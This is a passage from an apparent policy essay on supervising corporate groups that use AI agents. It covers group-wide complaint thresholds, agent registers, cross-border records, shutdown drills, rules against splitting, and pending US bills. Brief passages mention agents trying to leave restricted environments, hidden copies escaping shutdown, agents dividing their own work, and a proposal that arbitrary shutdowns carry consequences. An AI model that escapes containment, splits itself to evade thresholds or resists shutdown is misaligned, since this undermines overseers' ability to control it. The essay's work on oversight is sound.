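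A lead supervisor also has to understand the business it oversees, and AIG's supervisor did not. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. It cites FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, as an example of regulation that uses industry expertise. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how a similar body for AI could work. All frontier developers would have to follow the body's rules, and they could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

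Such a body might find it easier than a government agency to hire people who can read an agent's logs. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. Its members would also all be developers, so it would know little about how a staffing agency assigns shifts. A lead supervisor for groups that use agents would probably do better to borrow staff from the regulators of each business.

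### Thresholds for the whole group

California and New York already count affiliates' revenue when deciding which developers are large. A law could count complaints and incidents across a group in the same way, but it couldn't simply apply the limit for a single company to the group's total.

In the earlier example, a company had to report if it received 10 serious complaints about an agent in a quarter, and an ordinary company averaged 3. Suppose a harmful agent doubles the average to 6 at each of five companies, and complaints arrive independently. The table compares how often three rules would produce a report.

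| Rule | Five ordinary companies | Five companies with the harmful agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 complaints at any one company | 0.6% of quarters | 35% of quarters |
| 10 complaints across the group | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 25 complaints across the group | 1.1% | 84% |

A group limit of 10 would catch the harmful agent but would also make nearly every ordinary group of this size report every quarter. A limit of 25 would catch the harmful agent in most quarters and make an ordinary group report only about once in 90 quarters. The limit should therefore rise with the size of the group, so that groups with nothing wrong report less often. The rule for single companies should stay in force, because a problem confined to one company can go unnoticed in the group's total.

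Setting the limit requires knowing how many complaints are normal, and nobody has that figure for AI agents yet. A company that discourages complaints would also look safer than one that records them properly. If people could complain directly to the regulator, it could compare its own count with the company's.

### A register of agents, permissions and incidents

Since January 2025, EU financial firms have had to keep a register of their contracts for computing services, both for each company and for the group. A register of agents could be organized the same way. For each agent, it would name the company that uses it, the person responsible for it, and whoever operates it. It would also list what the agent may do, such as spending up to a certain amount, signing contracts, starting subagents or reading another company's files. Complaints and incidents would be recorded there with their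 dates, so that a supervisor could see whether problems began after someone changed the agent's permissions.

The register wouldn't have to contain agents' instructions, which companies will want to protect as trade secrets because they may be worth more than the agents' software. A company could instead file a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what the text says. Identical instructions produce the same fingerprint, so a match between two affiliates would show the supervisor that they use the same instructions. But changing a single comma produces a different fingerprint, so the supervisor would also need the right to read the originals when it had a good reason.

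The register should also contain as little personal information as possible. Counts of complaints and lists of permissions would usually be enough. The Digital Markets Act generally bars the platforms it covers from combining people's data across their services without consent, and an AI supervisor shouldn't give groups an excuse to pool their customers' data.

For most groups, cost is a more serious objection than secrecy. A law could limit the register to agents that can spend large sums, sign contracts or affect people's jobs, credit or safety, and leave out an assistant that drafts newsletters. Companies that manage staff access to their computer systems already keep similar records for people. Agents that employees use without approval wouldn't appear in the register, but an inspector could look for them by comparing it with the company's payments to AI developers and cloud providers.

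### Dealings between group companies

EU law requires financial conglomerates, which combine insurance with banking or investment business, to report significant transactions between their own companies at least once a year. A transaction counts as significant if it exceeds 5 percent of the capital the group must hold, unless supervisors choose another threshold.

Payments between companies are a poor measure of what their agents exchange. In the version of the staffing example where the Polish agency collected medical notes and the lender used rankings based on them, the companies might have paid each other nothing. Reports on agents should therefore also cover shared memory, transfers of personal data, and instructions that one company writes for another's agent. The Digital Markets Act has a related requirement that each platform company it covers give the Commission an independently audited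 description of how it profiles consumers across its main services.

Agents could make thousands of small deals a day, too many to report individually. A group with Toyota's 602 subsidiaries has 180,901 possible pairs of subsidiaries, though most would have no dealings between agents to report. The companies could report monthly totals for each pair and type of dealing. Both sides would have to keep detailed logs, which the supervisor could request and an inspector could compare. A dangerous transfer recorded in the wrong category would not show up in the totals, so the supervisor would also need to check samples of the logs.

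### Records in other countries

A supervisor in one country normally can't order a company in another to open its records. The most effective remedy has been to let foreign companies into a valuable market only if supervisors can see their records, as the United States did with foreign banks after the BCCI scandal.

Congress used the same approach for auditors in 2020. China had long kept American inspectors from examining the audit firms of Chinese companies that sold shares in the United States. The new law would ban trading in those companies' shares if China shut inspectors out for three years in a row, a limit Congress later cut to two. In December 2022 the US audit regulator announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

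A similar rule for agents could bar a company from using an agent for lending or hiring unless the supervisor can obtain its affiliates' records about that agent. This would work only on companies that want to do business in the supervisor's country. A company also could not meet the condition if privacy or secrecy law in an affiliate's country forbade disclosure. Requiring the local company to keep its own copy of the logs would avoid some of these conflicts, because the supervisor could then get the logs without asking anyone abroad.

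The supervisor would also need to understand the records. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can demand access to a company's data and algorithms, and explanations of both. Authorities would need permission to share what they learn. The AI Act currently restricts what the AI Office may do with the evidence it collects, so the Act would need an exception for sharing that evidence with other regulators of the same group.

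### Power over the parent and a way to stop the agent

The SEC's program for investment banks failed partly because a parent company could leave at any time. Supervision of AI agents would have to be compulsory for the parent, since the parent may have chosen the agent and written its instructions. Compulsory supervision would also remove the legal risk that discourages parents from monitoring their subsidiaries closely.

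A supervisor's power over a corporate group can extend to its structure. Under the Digital Markets Act, if the European Commission has found at least three breaches by a company within eight years, and the company has kept or strengthened its position, the Commission can order changes to the company's structure. It can also temporarily bar the company from acquisitions in the affected business. A supervisor of AI agents would more often need to order a parent company to correct shared instructions or stop an agent at every subsidiary.

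Stopping software everywhere it runs can be hard. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and a 2012 incident at the American brokerage Knight Capital shows why they need this ability. Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had obsolete code, which began sending millions of unintended orders. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to them. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

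An agent in several companies could have copies on many more machines, along with subagents, payment cards and scheduled tasks. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a "legal kill switch" that would let its registry withdraw an agent's legal authority. The paper also describes an NVIDIA product that runs on separate hardware and can quarantine an agent if it tries to leave its restricted environment. A supervisor would want both, because withdrawing authority protects only businesses that check the registry, and quarantine works only where someone has installed it. The supervisor should also be able to ask banks to block payments and developers to suspend accounts.

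The supervisor should require practice shutdowns, because shutting down an agent can itself cause harm. If the staffing group's agent went offline on payday, thousands of workers might not get their wages. In a yearly drill, each company could show that it can shut the agent down within an hour and that its staff can still pay people and fill urgent shifts. Where possible, the supervisor should stop only the dangerous function. A drill can't show that a shutdown would reach copies nobody knew about.

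### A rule against splitting

The Digital Markets Act presumes that a service is important enough to regulate if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. A company with 60 million users might try to avoid regulation by presenting one service as two with 30 million each. Article 13 forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" services to avoid the thresholds, by contract, technology or any other means. If the Commission suspects a company of doing this, it can demand the information it needs to decide whether it has.

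Apple's case shows how such a dispute can arise without any secrecy. Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, one for iPhones, one for iPads and one for Macs, and that only the iPhone version was large enough to regulate. In September 2023 the Commission decided that Safari was a single service. It didn't accuse Apple of illegal splitting, but the dispute was also about where one service ends and another begins. The act also lets the Commission regulate a service below the thresholds if other evidence shows its importance, including a conglomerate structure that lets the company combine data. The Commission used this power in 2024 to regulate the iPad's operating system.

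The most useful part of Article 13 for AI agents is the rule that splitting doesn't prevent the Commission from designating the company. An AI law could likewise count all copies that share instructions, credentials or memory as one agent, regardless of the names companies gave them or the reasons for the split. The count shouldn't depend on intent because it may be impossible to prove why an agent divided its own work. Fines could be limited to people who split an agent deliberately.

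A rule against splitting still requires constant attention. Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, compare enforcing it to the fairground game in which another mole pops up each time the player hits one. The act helps the Commission keep up by requiring the platform companies to tell it about planned acquisitions in the digital sector before completing them, even those too small for ordinary merger rules. The supervisor of a group's AI agents would need similar notice when the group bought a company or moved an existing agent to another subsidiary.

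### The five-company group again

If these rules applied to the invented staffing group, with Spain's AI authority as the lead, the parent would have to report because the group's 30 complaints exceed the limit of 25. Even if the number of complaints varied randomly, the group would have about a 97 percent chance of passing the limit at least once in two quarters.

The authority would then open the register and find that all five companies had the same instructions and shared one record of workers' reliability. It could ask for the logs of the workers who had complained and find that many had reported injuries. The reports on internal dealings would show that the lender's agent read the same record. The authority could order the parent to take injury reports out of the record and have people assign shifts until the agent passed a new test, but let the agent continue to run the payroll.

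| Overseer | What it would now learn | What it still might not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI authority | All 30 complaints, and what the five agents share | Harm that nobody complained about |
| AI authorities in Portugal, Italy and Poland | The group's total and the Spanish findings | Evidence that Spanish law keeps confidential |
| Spanish financial regulator | That the lender relies on the agencies' records | Whether unrelated lenders use similar records |
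| Developers X and Y | Which of their accounts belong to the group, if the lead tells them | What the agent asks the other developer's model |
| Parent's board | Complaints and shared data at every subsidiary | Agents that staff use without approval |

Some activity would remain outside this system. If an unrelated agency bought the same agent from the same contractor but kept separate records, its complaints wouldn't count toward the group's total. The banks that dealt with Archegos had the same problem. In both cases, the remedy is a record organized by agent or client instead of by group. The contractor would be best placed to keep the agent's record.

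If an affiliate stored the shared record in a country that forbids disclosure, the Spanish authority might learn that the record existed but be unable to read it. The authority could still bar the Spanish companies from using the record, and authorities in the other countries could bar their own companies from using it.

Openly released models are harder to supervise, because anyone with suitable hardware can run one without an account at a developer. Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that rules on frontier AI development are much harder to enforce than earlier controls on technology with military uses, because compliance is hard to verify. But he considers it broadly feasible to regulate AI's domestic applications. The staffing case fits this view, since an inspector might never find a model on a manager's own computer, but the records of companies the inspector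 could visit would still contain the refused shifts, wage payments and complaints.

A group report with no warnings could also make other authorities less careful, much as regulators relied on Luxembourg and on AIG's supervisor. To reduce this danger, each report should list the companies, countries and agents it doesn't cover. National authorities should keep inspecting the companies in their own countries, and should occasionally test whether the lead supervisor finds a problem they already know about.

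### Regulating the developer as a company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose focusing regulation on the few companies that build the most powerful models. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

They prefer this to rules based on a model's training, because such rules can miss small models that become powerful. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics in 2024, though its training probably used too little computing power to reach the threshold in a California bill of that year. Combining models can also create risks. For example, a developer might have one very capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.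 The argument for supervising a group of companies as a whole therefore also applies to the models within a single company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer might split its research spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. It could, for example, spread $1.8 billion over three companies at $600 million each. They reply that the law already has tools for this, including veil piercing and the common control tests in banking. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related companies, and labor law sometimes treats affiliates as one employer. They add that the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so any attempt at evasion would be obvious.

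That is convincing for frontier developers, but veil piercing is by far the weakest of these tools because courts use it unpredictably and usually after the harm has occurred. A clear definition of control would be better. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording refers only to "an individual or entity", so lawmakers would have to add affiliates.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works less well for the businesses that use agents, which number in the thousands and are hard to pick out. The staffing group spends nothing on frontier research, so the rule wouldn't apply to it. Rules for developers X and Y might still help, for example by requiring them to test whether their models tend to penalize people who report injuries. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't present their approach as the only form of regulation, and it would work well alongside group-wide supervision of agents.

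### Using a corporate group for oversight

Other proposals would use separate companies to make an agent easier to control. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that a human-controlled holding company own an operating company that an AI runs day to day. The holding company could veto the AI's decisions or shut it down. The operating company's articles would limit its purpose and forbid some activities, such as weapons work. The operating company would have to keep secure logs of important decisions, publish quarterly reports and have an annual outside audit. A crime or serious security breach would automatically suspend the AI's authority, and the holding company would take over. Brensing is developing a pilot with a company in Cyprus.

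The arrangement helps an overseer by identifying a human who can stop the AI and by keeping the AI's contracts and money apart from those of other businesses. Critics object that it merely moves responsibility from one company to another. Brensing replies that the holding company bears ultimate liability and that courts can pierce the corporate veil if someone uses the structure to evade the law. Victims can't count on a court to do that, so a written guarantee from the holding company would protect them much better.

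Brensing also wants arbitrary shutdowns to carry consequences, to encourage cooperation between people and AI systems that may one day have interests of their own. A supervisor may need to stop an agent before there is proof of wrongdoing, but the human in charge might hesitate if a mistaken stop brought legal trouble. The proposal leaves most oversight to the owner and its auditors. If one person controlled ten such pairs of companies, an outside authority would still have to combine their reports.

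Okuno and Okuno proposed a similar design in 2025, using a series LLC, a company divided into compartments, called series, that can each have their own assets and debts. As Brensing describes it, a master LLC would manage the AI model and each use of the model would have its own series. A related article, *Legal frameworks for AI service business participants*, examines series LLCs mainly as a way to protect AI businesses from liability.

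*Modular Legal Personhood for AI Use Cases* (2026) develops the idea into a method of oversight. Every series would have the same basic contract, covering matters such as records and shutdown, with added terms for its use. A series for sorting hospital patients, for example, could have its own rules on human review. The company would have to reassess a series if its use changed significantly. According to the paper, legal separation achieves little if the series lacks its own records, staff and money, or if nobody has the power to correct it. The paper also states that the parent must remain responsible, and that an ordinary subsidiary or an internal charter could serve the same purpose.

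A common contract for every use of an agent would make a group register much easier to compile. But a series can also limit what victims recover, as Carlton's ten taxi companies did. Delaware lets an LLC create a protected series without a separate public filing, so outsiders may find series even harder to count than subsidiaries. A supervisor could accept the design if the master LLC guaranteed each series' debts and gave the supervisor a current list of the series. Nobody has tested either proposal in practice, so it isn't known whether a company would keep to the separation when it became inconvenient.

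### Supervision sector by sector

A government could instead leave each use of AI to the regulator that already oversees that field. The financial regulator would examine the lender and a labor inspector would examine the staffing agencies, with no new authority above them. This would be cheaper than consolidated supervision and would concentrate less power in one body. The regulators would also know what normal lending or shift allocation looks like, which a new AI authority would have to learn.

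But rules for particular uses can become very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit or other services. They point out that a social network's algorithm helps decide who sees a job advertisement, so a small business might have needed an assessment just to post one. The register would limit the duties to agents with significant powers, which should avoid most such cases.

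Sector regulators would also struggle to supervise the staffing group, because the harm passes from employment to credit. The labor inspector might find the workers' record without knowing that a lender used it. Sector regulators are probably best placed to do most of the inspections, as long as a lead supervisor compares their results and can send inspectors back with better questions.

### The bills before Congress

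The main American bills concern AI developers, not the corporate groups that use their models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as bipartisan, and PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that it did not directly cover most businesses that deploy AI.

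On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The act would require large frontier developers to have independent audits and publish transparency reports, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committees but none had reached the House floor.

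On November 19, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline for another bipartisan bill on AI safety (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Whether the bill would cover businesses that use AI will depend on its wording.

It is also unclear whether the federal bills would count affiliates' revenue. A news report carried by ArcaMax says the June draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue, but the report doesn't mention affiliates. California's SB 53 explicitly includes their revenue. Without similar wording, a developer in a very large group might fall below a federal threshold.

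Supporters of the FRONTIER Act hope it will create a market for independent checks. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI policy organization, calls for competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Such firms could also check the registers of corporate groups that use agents, though Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows the risk of letting clients choose and pay their auditors. A government supervisor could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the verifiers.

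Congress could help group-wide supervision with a much smaller change, by requiring developers to record the ultimate parent of each large business customer. Developer X would then know that its Spanish, Portuguese and Italian accounts belonged to one group, and a supervisor could ask X and Y for all five accounts without first working out who owned them.
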